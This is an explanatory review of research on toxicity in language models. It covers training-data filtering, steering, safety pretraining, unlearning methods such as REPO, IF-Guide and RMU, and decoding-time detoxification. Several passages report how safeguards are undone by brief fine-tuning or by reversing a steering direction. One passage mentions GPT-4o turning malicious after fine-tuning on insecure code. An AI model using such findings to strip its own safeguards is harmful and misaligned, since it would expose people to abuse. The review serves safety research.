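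| Documents removed from C4 | Data kept | Recognition (AUC) | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Toxic output, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | 90.1 | 49.6% | 87.8% |
| None | 100% | 88.9 | 41.8% | 84.6% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | 88.1 | 40.3% | 81.1% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | 87.5 | 34.8% | 71.3% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | 87.3 | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | 84.3 | 19.8% | 55.0% |

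Stricter filters made the models less able both to generate toxic text and to recognize it. Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 cut toxic output on non-toxic prompts by more than a quarter and lowered recognition by only 1.6 points. At 0.3, recognition fell by 4.6 points, with most of the loss on DynaHate, a set of deliberately difficult examples. The AUC on DynaHate's last round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

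The smaller differences may be partly noise. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of results for unfiltered C4, which differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test but by only about 0.1 on average. The strictest filter also discarded 39% of the data, and a model trained on less data may do worse at everything. The inverse filter suggests that data loss isn't the whole explanation, because it discarded 8% of the data, yet recognition improved and question answering improved by 1.7% on average.

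Every model was fine-tuned on labelled abuse before the recognition test. The filtered models' deficit is more impressive because it remained after 10,000 steps of this training. But the test can't measure how well a filtered model would recognise abuse without fine-tuning.

Even the strictest filter left a model that wrote something toxic after 55% of toxic prompts. Filtering made priming weaker without ending it.

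The same toxicity threshold can remove very different shares of data in different papers. Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more, but Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of their data at that threshold. One difference is that Longpre and colleagues had restored the pages that C4's word list deletes, which made up about 21% of their data. Even if all of those pages scored above 0.5, the filter would have removed only about 22%, so the two teams probably also scored documents differently.

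### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data instead of filtering it out. Lee and colleagues had found that DPO bypasses the parts of a model that produce toxic text but doesn't remove them. Li and Chen's group reasoned that if safety training can only suppress toxicity, it might work better on a model that represents toxicity clearly.

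Their reasoning depends on how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If each concept *i* has a direction *vᵢ* of length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

*Eᵢ* = max |*vᵢ·vⱼ*|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

An entanglement of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others. When directions overlap, steering has side effects. Suppose the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical vocabulary. Moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also moves them 8 units along the medical direction, which could damage answers about medicine. With an overlap of 0.3, they would move 3 units along the medical direction.

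Li and colleagues first trained tiny models that had to represent 12 patterns as directions in four dimensions. At least one pair of directions must then overlap by at least √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, but adding examples of them reduced the entanglement. Toxicity is rare in a filtered corpus, so by analogy its direction should be badly entangled there.

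To test this on real text, the team trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The training data for each version contained the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4, plus between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Because the amount of C4 stayed fixed, no version did worse for lack of ordinary text. The team trained every version twice, with different random seeds.

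Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan text classified ToxiGen statements slightly more accurately than probes on the clean model. The average gain across attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) was between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points. The 4chan model also had more heads with highly accurate probes, which matters more because the team's steering method uses only the best 30 heads. The team also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 11 toxic ones for the 4chan model and 6 for the clean model. This adds little evidence because the counts are small and come from only one pair of models.

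Steering had a much larger effect. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on data containing 10% 4chan text, which responded best to steering. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. The last column shows the loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means steering damaged the model more.

| Model | Steering | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
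| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model on both benchmarks. With weak steering, the 4chan model's ToxiGen score was less than half the clean model's.

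### Does the advantage hold at equal cost?

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength is somewhat unfair because the same strength damages the 4chan model more. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary text by 0.61, so the model gave the correct next token a little over half the probability it gave before. The clean model's loss rose by only 0.28.

A fairer comparison holds the loss constant. Drawing straight lines between the clean model's results gives an estimate of its toxicity at the 4chan model's losses:

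| Loss | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |

The 4chan model keeps a large advantage on ToxiGen, but on RealToxicityPrompts its advantage is small at the lower loss and almost disappears at the higher one. The team trained its probes on ToxiGen statements. If the same probes guided the steering, that could explain why steering worked so much better on ToxiGen.

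The two models can also be compared at equal loss, since both had a loss of 2.62 when given a written instruction to avoid toxic content. The instruction lowered the 4chan model's toxicity scores to 29.1 on ToxiGen and 24.8 on RealToxicityPrompts, modestly below the clean model's 32.1 and 31.0.

Results for ordinary safety training depend on the method. After supervised fine-tuning, the two models had similar ToxiGen scores (39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the 4chan model). After DPO, the scores were 38.9 and 27.5, at almost the same loss, and the gap on RealToxicityPrompts was larger still (29.7 and 13.0). This is probably the strongest result in the paper, since developers actually use DPO. However, DPO hardly changed the clean model, whose ToxiGen score started at 41.4. The preference data came from a general-purpose collection, and training aimed at toxicity might have closed some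 of the gap.

With steering, toxicity rose again once 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, though it stayed below the clean model's.

It is doubtful whether these findings apply to current models, because the experiment was so small. The best model was trained on roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan. By the earlier estimate, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens could include about 30 billion from hateful or violent pages, more than Li and colleagues used in total to train any of their models. If a model needs a certain amount of toxic text to represent toxicity clearly, large models already have plenty and would gain nothing from more. They might still gain if the representation depends on the share of the data that is toxic. The experiment raised the amount and the share together, so it can't show which one matters.

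Adding toxic text also relies on the suppression staying in place. Anyone with the model's parameters can leave out the steering, and would then have a more toxic model than the one trained on clean data. The results support part of the argument about refusal, since exposure to toxic text improved recognition and control, but it also made the model better at generating such text.

### Rewriting, refusals and warning tags

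Developers can also rewrite harmful documents, keeping the subject but changing how it is presented. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5. They used a language model to rewrite documents scoring 1 to 3 so that the text explained the harm. For example, a bare caption for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. They turned documents scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal with reasons, and then turned these dialogues into articles of moral education.

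The last measure was a warning tag, a special token that the team inserted at random points in unsafe documents. The tags made up 5% of the documents' length. A model trained on this text learns to predict the tag when the text is turning harmful. As the model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, and picks among the rest. Like self-debiasing, this method uses the model's own predictions to recognise harmful text.

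The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on these mixtures and gave them all safety training. Afterwards, the models looked equally safe. The standard model complied with 1.6% of harmful requests, and the fully treated model, without the search, complied with 0.7%. The team then fine-tuned each model on harmless school mathematics problems and tested it again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics training |
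|---|---|
| All documents, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 23.0% |
| With warning tags and the search added | 8.3% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text cannot learn how to respond to it. That is possible, but the five-point gap could also be chance if, as seems likely, each figure comes from a single training run. Adding rewritten documents, refusals and moral education had a much larger effect, together lowering the rate by about 21 points from the filtered model's level.

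The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but its numbers do not support this. Its chart shows a drop of 2.1 points at that step, to 23.0%, while its text gives the rate as 20.0%, which would make the drop 5.1 points. Adding refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points. The largest drop came with the tags and the search, but that protection lasts only while someone runs the search. The timing of the tags also mattered. When the team introduced them only in fine-tuning, the model still complied with about 30% of requests after the mathematics training.

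These percentages measure compliance with harmful requests, so they don't contradict the finding that filtering makes models write less toxic text. A model can become less abusive and also easier to talk into answering a question about fraud.

Labels have been less reliable against toxicity. Li and colleagues tested two earlier methods that label training text with its toxicity score or a plain description such as "non-toxic", then prompt the model for non-toxic text. These methods lowered the toxicity score on ToxiGen from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, but on RealToxicityPrompts only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. CTRL's source markers had the same weakness when the prompt contained web text.

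### Filtering that lasts

Filtering has worked most clearly on knowledge of biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on subjects related to biological weapons. Their simplest filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the last phase of training, they used a gentler version that passed such documents to a classifier, which decided which ones to drop.

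The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless science, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. The unfiltered model got 43.6% right and the model with the gentler filter got 33.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder format that didn't let the models compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Scores on general knowledge hardly changed.

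The ignorance was also hard to reverse. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model typically fail within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a leading method of suppressing knowledge.

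The filtered models still did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer, so filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to use it.

### Knowledge and propensity

These results seem to conflict with those on toxicity and compliance. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities. In their account, knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. A propensity, such as rudeness or willingness to comply, is a style of response that doesn't depend on precise facts.

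The proposal makes sense given what a model can infer from the rest of its training data. If only a few hundred documents describe a laboratory technique, a model trained without them cannot infer the details. Insults don't require such specific information. A model that has learned what "worthless" means and how to address a person can combine the two, even if its training data contained no insults. Luccioni and Viviano's suggestion that models may combine innocuous examples into something offensive is consistent with this explanation, as is the toxicity that remains after very strict filtering.

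O'Brien and colleagues tested their idea on two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt with about 1,200 steps of training on harmful examples, and it was considerably more vulnerable than the unfiltered model to one kind of prompt-based attack.

This is what the proposal predicts, but the comparison with biology is loose. The biology models had four times as many parameters and no chat training. The team tested them for knowledge of facts and the other models for compliance with requests, many of which have little to do with abusive language. The filters probably differed in thoroughness too, as harmfulness is harder to define than a scientific subject. Any of these differences could account for some of the contrast. The weakness to prompts may not be specific to propensities either,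 since the biology models also recovered when the context supplied the information they lacked.

In work on emergent misalignment, fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it malicious on unrelated subjects. A propensity can therefore return easily, even when the fine-tuning data contains no examples of it. But GPT-4o had presumably been pretrained on a great deal of malicious text, so the result is weaker evidence that the propensity would appear in a model never trained on such text.

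A thorough filter could keep a model from learning slurs and coded terms that only members of a hate group understand, because these are specific words. The proposal therefore implies that a well-filtered model might not know many hateful terms but still be able to insult someone in ordinary words.

To test the proposal directly, researchers could remove abusive text from the training data as thoroughly as O'Brien and colleagues removed biology text, using a model of the same size. They would then train the model on abusive text and count the steps until it was as toxic as an unfiltered model. If that took thousands of steps, the proposal would be wrong about toxicity. The proposal would also be in doubt if a well-filtered model regained some precise body of knowledge after a few dozen steps. Researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as a propensity, for instance by how many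 separate facts the behaviour requires. Otherwise they could call anything that survives filtering a propensity, and no result could disprove the proposal.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter can also work on single words and phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters to be ignorant of medicine, which served as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. A classifier flagged the medical tokens in each document. In one version of the method, called loss masking, the model still reads these tokens but does not learn to predict them. The loss for a document becomes

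*L* = −Σ *mₜ* log *p*(*xₜ* | earlier tokens)

where *mₜ* is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. In the other version, removal, a placeholder also replaces the flagged tokens, so the model never sees them.

Removing tokens was much more effective than removing whole documents. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document removal, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

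A model may not need to know much about a subject to learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models and an unfiltered one to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model with document filtering did poorly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

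The token-filtered models could recognize medical text but had hardly learned to write it, so recognition was far from enough for generation. Orgad and colleagues could not settle whether it is nearly enough, because their models had already learned to write harmful answers. A probe on the token-filtered models' activations could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as a probe on the unfiltered model. But another language model judged the filtered models' answers to health questions to be about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Restoring their ability to predict medical text took 13 times as much training text as restoring it after a leading method had erased the knowledge from a finished model.

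However, the recognition was crude. The same models did poorly at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think that the models had learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to refuse a whole subject. They argue that toxicity is different because most of the words in toxic text also appear in other contexts. "Animal" is harmless in a sentence about zoos but may be hateful in one about immigrants, so unfamiliarity would not help much in recognising the hateful use. That would explain how filtering can make medicine easier to refuse but toxicity harder to recognise.

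Nobody in these studies tried token filtering on toxic language, but loss masking seems to have one advantage over deleting hostile threads. Deleting some threads leaves the rest just as likely to end in a toxic reply, as in the earlier example. If half of 100 hostile threads end in a toxic reply and a token filter masks 90% of those replies, the model learns from 50 civil replies and 5 toxic ones, so the toxic share falls from 50% to about 9%. The model would also still read the abuse as context, which might preserve some of its ability to recognize abuse. But the filter needs a classifier that can find abusive words reliably, and that would be much harder for veiled contempt than for medical terms.

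Toxic tokens that a filter misses could matter a lot. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but Rathi and Radford recall that it picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrases quoted in them. A model could learn abusive language in the same way from quotes in news reports and court records.

### What filters delete by mistake

The false alarms described earlier become more serious when a classifier filters training data. Perspective's 32% score for the harmless comment by a Black woman is above the strictest threshold in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* and every threshold Welbl and colleagues used. Each of these filters would delete her comment and keep the same comment from a French man. Real documents are longer, so one sentence would rarely determine whether a filter removes them, but a forum where people often mention who they are could lose many harmless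 pages.

Word lists have a similar effect. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the 2021 audit of C4, found that the dataset's word list disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. Classifiers can be just as indiscriminate. When Becker and colleagues tested the Perspective classifier on texts about gay people, its false alarms far outnumbered its correct flags. The ratio could well be worse on the open web, where hateful pages are rarer than in their test set.

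Such errors can defeat the purpose of filtering. A model that has read little ordinary writing by or about a group has less evidence for telling a hateful remark about that group from a harmless one. That may be why the filtered models of Welbl and colleagues handled writing by or about such groups worse. Token filtering could reduce the damage because it removes only the flagged words from a page, but a biased classifier would still choose them.

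Filters for general quality can also have side effects. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on quality-filtered C4 scored 7% to 11% higher for toxic output than a model trained on all of C4. But removing the highest-quality documents also raised toxic output by about 10%, so some of the increase may be chance variation between models.

### What developers disclose

Quality filters used to be far more common than toxicity filters. Longpre and colleagues list 17 well-known models from 2018 to 2023. All 17 had some form of quality filtering, but only four had a toxicity filter: Google's T5 and LaMDA, DeepMind's Chinchilla, and BLOOM, an open multilingual model. GPT-3 and the first LLaMA had no toxicity filter on record.

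Most leading developers now do some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, who cited documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta in February 2026. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed statements from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and found none that specified what the company had filtered, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a model rarely writes toxic text because its training data contained little of it or because the model learned to suppress it.

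## Attempts to remove toxicity from a model

Several teams have tried to remove toxicity from a trained model, or to train against it directly, rather than filter the training data. They report deeper changes than ordinary safety training makes. Such a method counts as removal only if it makes toxic behaviour hard to bring back.

### The relearning test

In a relearning test, researchers train the treated model on toxic text and count the steps until its toxicity returns to a chosen level. They repeat this with a new model of the same design that never learned toxic language, such as one trained on thoroughly filtered data. The ratio of the two counts, *n*_treated/*n*_new, should be about 1 if the treatment removed the toxicity and far below 1 if it only suppressed it. If the treated model needs 50 steps and the new one needs 5,000, the ratio is 0.01, so the treated model must have kept most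 of what the new one had to learn. But if the new model also needs only 50 steps, toxic language is simply quick to learn, and the fast return is not evidence against the treatment.

A low toxicity score can't replace this test, because very different models can have the same score. If a model answers hostile comments with an insult 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), a treatment that multiplies those odds by e^−5 lowers the rate to about 0.17%. Another model might have the same rate because it has learned few insults. Retraining the first model to produce insults only requires reversing that one shift, while the second would have to learn the insults.

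### Making toxic and harmless text look alike

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) designed a method called REPO to pass tests of this kind, and describe it in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. It uses the pairs of toxic and harmless continuations that Lee and colleagues made for their DPO experiment. Each training step has four parts:

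1. The model processes a prompt with its toxic continuation, and the same prompt with its harmless one.
2. A discriminator, a very small second network, receives the last layer's activations for each token and estimates the probability that the token belongs to the toxic text. Training makes the discriminator more accurate.
3. The same step changes the language model's parameters in the opposite direction, so that the discriminator does worse.
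4. An anchor keeps the model's predictions on the harmless text close to those of a frozen copy of the original.

The language model minimises

α × *L*_anchor − (1 − α) × *L*_disc

where *L*_anchor is the KL divergence from the frozen copy, *L*_disc is the discriminator's loss, and α sets the balance (0.2 for GPT-2 small). If the discriminator can only guess, it gives every token a probability of 0.5, and its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. That is the state REPO aims for.

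REPO counts as preference training only because it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected text; it doesn't use the DPO loss. Making the last layer's activations the same for both texts should affect what the model writes, because those activations alone determine the next-token probabilities. A model halfway through an insult would then continue as if it had written something civil.

On GPT-2 small, REPO lowered the average Perspective score on 1,199 hard prompts from RealToxicityPrompts from 0.512 to 0.191. Perplexity on Wikipedia text barely changed, from 28.0 to 28.2. (Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better.) Training only on the harmless continuations lowered the score to just 0.445 and raised perplexity to 45.8.

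The discriminator's design also mattered, since toxicity fell only to 0.240 with a simpler, linear one. A linear discriminator can miss a difference that a slightly more capable one still finds, so a discriminator's failure doesn't prove that the information is gone.

### Does toxicity come back after REPO?

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also treated two larger base models, GPT-2 medium and Gemma-2B, and then trained them three times on ten random toxic examples. The table compares REPO with DPO and with RMU, a method for making models forget dangerous knowledge. The scores are averages on the same hard prompts, and the last column gives the share of the original reduction in toxicity that training on the ten examples undid.

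| Model and method | Untreated | Treated | After ten toxic examples | Reduction undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 29% |
| GPT-2 medium, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 46% |
| GPT-2 medium, RMU | 0.513 | 0.363 | 0.463 | 67% |
| Gemma-2B, REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 15% |
| Gemma-2B, DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 25% |
| Gemma-2B, RMU | 0.486 | 0.356 | 0.579 | more than all |

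REPO held up best, but ten examples still undid between a seventh and a third of its effect. The experiments compared REPO with other treatments but not with a model that had never been toxic, so the results rank the methods but don't show that any of them removes toxicity. The missing comparison matters because ten examples made the model in the last row more toxic than it had been before any treatment, so they can evidently add toxicity as well as restore it.

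Retraining on harmless examples avoids this problem, because any toxicity that returns can't have come from the examples. After such training, the REPO version of GPT-2 medium scored 0.207, almost unchanged, and the DPO version's score rose slightly, from 0.224 to 0.237. This is encouraging for REPO, but harmless training hardly affected the DPO version either, and DPO is known to leave the mechanisms that produce toxicity in place. Another check would be whether a model retrained on ten toxic examples also uses insults that don't appear in them, since it could only have kept those from before the retraining.

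REPO also resisted two other kinds of attack better than DPO did, though for one of them the difference in GPT-2 medium was tiny.

The evidence from inside the models is mixed. REPO changed the parameters more than DPO did, mainly in the later layers, and in the plotted examples, activations changed mostly at the toxic tokens. But the value vectors most closely aligned with toxicity still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before, as they do after DPO. REPO instead changed how strongly the text activated them. That fits suppression better than removal, although the paper describes REPO as erasure.

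REPO's learning rate was also two to five times as high as DPO's. This could partly explain why REPO changed the parameters more, and the team cites earlier work in which larger changes made relearning harder. But a high learning rate isn't enough to make a method's effect hard to undo, since RMU's rate was at least as high as REPO's and its effect was easier to undo.

### Training against the most toxic tokens

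In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning toxicity during pretraining. Their method, IF-Guide, looks for the training tokens that most promote toxic output and trains the model to avoid them.

To find these tokens, it uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one piece of training data counted slightly more. The influence of a training token *x* on a toxic text *c* is approximately

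∇log *p*(*c*) · *H*⁻¹ ∇log *p*(*x*)

Each ∇ term is the change in the parameters that would most increase that log probability, and *H* is a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. The influence is positive if learning to predict *x* also makes *c* more likely.

This hardly worked when used in the standard way. The team scored whole training documents for their influence on toxic text, removed the highest-scoring 10% and retrained a small model, but toxicity fell by a tenth at most. Removing half the data lowered toxicity by only a third. The highest-scoring documents were full of common tokens such as "the", which make all text more likely, toxic or not.

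IF-Guide therefore subtracts each token's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text. It gives priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens, includes the token on either side of each one, and flags at most 2% of the training data. The training loss is then

*L* = −Σ_unflagged log *p*(*x*) + λ Σ_flagged log *p*(*x*)

With λ at 0, the model isn't trained to predict the flagged tokens, as in the loss masking that Rathi and Radford tried on medical text. With λ at 1, the setting the team chose, the model learns to make those tokens less likely. With λ above 1, training became unstable and models repeated the same tokens endlessly.

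The table shows results for Pythia-1B, trained on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, with toxicity scored by Detoxify.

| Training | Toxicity probability, all prompts | Toxic prompts only | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.1% | 84.8% | 18.7 |
| Pages with banned words removed | 44.8% | 63.7% | 18.5 |
| Documents scoring above 0.25 removed | 35.7% | 51.3% | 18.6 |
| Standard, then DPO | 43.3% | 69.2% | 19.1 |
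| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 10.1% | 22.2 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than filtering or DPO did, but it made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. This decline was smaller when Coalson and colleagues applied the method to models that were already pretrained, including one with 12 billion parameters. In these models, toxicity probability fell by a factor of 4 to 11, and perplexity rose by at most 6.5%.

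The table may overstate the benefit, because Detoxify both selected the toxic examples that guided the method and scored the results. With another classifier, designed for veiled toxicity, the probability for Pythia-1B fell from 56.3% to 23.0%. This is a reduction by a factor of 2.4 instead of 9, though still better than filtering or DPO.

An extra test on Pythia-410M separated the effect of choosing tokens from the effect of penalising them. Leaving the flagged tokens out of the loss gave a toxicity probability of 26.3%, compared with 33.4% for removing toxic documents. Penalising the tokens lowered it to 8.5%. Loss masking therefore works on toxic language, at least with this way of choosing tokens, but most of IF-Guide's advantage comes from the penalty.

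The method might be affordable for large companies. Scoring a billion tokens with a 160-million-parameter model took 7.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would take 75,000 hours, or about three days on a thousand processors. This assumes that such a small model could pick the right tokens for a much larger one. The team tested this only for models up to about 12 times the size of the scoring model.

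### Do these models lack a toxic direction?

Coalson and colleagues argue that models trained with IF-Guide "inherently lack" the toxic directions found in other models. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations of a middle layer into next-token probabilities as though it were the last layer. On 426 prompts that led the standard Pythia-1B to predict a toxic word, the average probability of that word rose steeply from around layer 10 and reached 0.16. In the DPO version, it rose the same way until the last three layers and ended at 0.13. In the IF-Guide version, it never exceeded 0.004.

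Their steering experiment suggests that a direction for toxicity does exist. They took the difference between the average activations for 5,000 toxic and 5,000 harmless prompts, and added multiples of it to the last layer. In the standard model, changing the multiple from −5 to +5 raised toxicity from 0.47 to 0.69. In the IF-Guide model, adding the direction had no effect, but subtracting it raised both expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability to 1.0.

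The team concludes that IF-Guide works at least partly through a learned direction that suppresses toxicity. Reversing this one direction brought out toxic words on every prompt, so the model must still contain what it needs to produce them. The reported scores measure toxicity and not fluency, so the output may have been little more than repeated swear words, but the model still needed information about which words to repeat.

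The penalty probably explains this. To make an insult unlikely where one would normally come next, the model has to learn which contexts lead to insults and which words they involve. It would need much the same information to write them. Training with λ at 0 ignores the flagged tokens and so doesn't teach the model this information, which means it might come closer to removing toxicity despite the model's higher toxicity score. A relearning test on both versions could settle this, but Coalson and colleagues did not report one. They did find that IF-Guide about halved the success rate of one automated attack compared with DPO.

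### Whether the treated models still recognise toxicity

Given the argument about refusal, it is worth checking whether the models can still recognize toxicity, but neither team tested this directly. The IF-Guide steering experiment comes closest, because it used a direction computed from the average difference between toxic and harmless prompts. Steering with this direction had a strong effect on toxicity, which would be unlikely if the difference were only the kind found between any two sets of prompts. The IF-Guide model therefore probably still distinguishes toxic prompts from harmless ones, though how accurately it could classify comments is unknown.

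REPO is more likely to damage recognition, since it trains the model until a classifier can't distinguish toxic tokens from harmless ones. But the classifier only uses the last layer, and earlier layers could still carry the information. Gemma-2B did as well after REPO as before on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge (42.2% and 41.8%), but MMLU doesn't test whether a model can recognise abuse. To check this, researchers could train new probes at every layer of the treated model and ask the model to label comments. If the model couldn't label them correctly, REPO would be a poor choice for a model that has to moderate a forum.

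### Why a method for forgetting facts does poorly on toxicity

Unlearning means training a model to forget something it has learned, and researchers have developed many methods for unlearning dangerous knowledge. RMU, a standard example, pushes the activations *h* for text the model should forget towards a random direction *u* by minimising ‖*h* − *cu*‖², where *c* sets the length of the target. A second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were.

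Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried to use one objective to unlearn both knowledge and toxicity in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their improved version of RMU lowered toxicity by only 2–3%. RMU was similarly weak in the REPO experiments, where it also made GPT-2 small write largely unintelligible text after toxic prompts.

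The contrast between removing toxicity and removing facts is less sharp than it sounds. When used to remove dangerous knowledge, ordinary RMU clearly improved only one of the four models on a score that combines forgetting with general ability. The team's version improved three, but the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, scored zero because its general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing.

Atil and colleagues attribute the failure on toxicity to the way models represent it. They trained probes at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the toxicity direction changes with depth. Most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so erasing the direction from one layer would leave much of the information in others. Their alternative works on nine layers at once and minimises

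Σ (*hᵢ*·*wᵢ*)²

for toxic text, where *hᵢ* is the activation at layer *i* and *wᵢ* is that layer's toxicity direction. This lowered toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model. In tests on Llama, changing one or two layers had almost no effect, while larger groups that included middle and late layers did much better.

This is a modest gain, and it may not have come from erasing the directions. In the Qwen model, the activations in some late layers came to point much more strongly along the toxicity direction during training, which is the opposite of the goal. The formula also constrains only toxic text. If harmless text still has a clearly negative value along the same direction, a classifier can tell the two apart even when the toxic value is zero. The team didn't run a relearning test.

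REPO seems consistent with these results, even though its discriminator uses only one layer. That layer is the last, so no later layer can rebuild what training removes, and the training signal still reaches the earlier layers. Model size could also matter, since the largest model in the REPO study has about 2 billion parameters.

### Detoxifying a model while it runs

Other methods leave the parameters alone and change how the model picks its words. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, introduced one called SASA. They ran about 2 million of Jigsaw's labelled comments through a model and calculated the boundary that best separates the activations of toxic comments from those of harmless ones. As the model writes, SASA checks on which side of the boundary each likely next token would put the text, and adjusts the probabilities:

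*p*_new(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) × exp(β*m*(*x*))

Here *m*(*x*) is between 0 and 1 and is larger the further the text with *x* added lies on the harmless side, and β sets the strength.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an aligned model, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.727 and a toxicity probability of 89.2% on the hard prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. With SASA at its strongest setting, these figures fell to 0.234 and 17.1%. On Llama-2-7B, a base model, expected maximum toxicity fell less, from 0.87 to 0.426. Ko and colleagues suggest that an aligned model's activations carry more information about toxicity, and that this gives SASA a better boundary between toxic and non-toxic text. The two models belong to different generations, which could also explain the difference.

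Like self-debiasing and the steering by Li and colleagues, SASA uses the model's own ability to recognize toxicity to guard against it. SASA would probably combine badly with REPO, which is meant to erase the boundary that SASA needs.

SASA's effect also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* tested SASA at a temperature of 0.1, which raises the odds between two words to the tenth power. Odds of 3 to 1 become about 59,000 to 1, so the model nearly always picks the most likely word, and SASA's adjustments rarely change which word that is. In GPT-2 Large, SASA reduced the share of hard prompts with a toxic continuation only from 63.9% to about 62%.

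The same paper proposes TIDE, a method that needs no training or labelled examples. The model writes a continuation, and Perspective scores its toxicity. If the score is 0.5 or more, TIDE makes small random changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens, and observes how each change affects the score. It then moves the embeddings in the direction that seems to lower toxicity, and repeats this until the score is below 0.5. GPT-2 Large needed about three rounds on average. The changes are so small that the altered embeddings still correspond to the same words.

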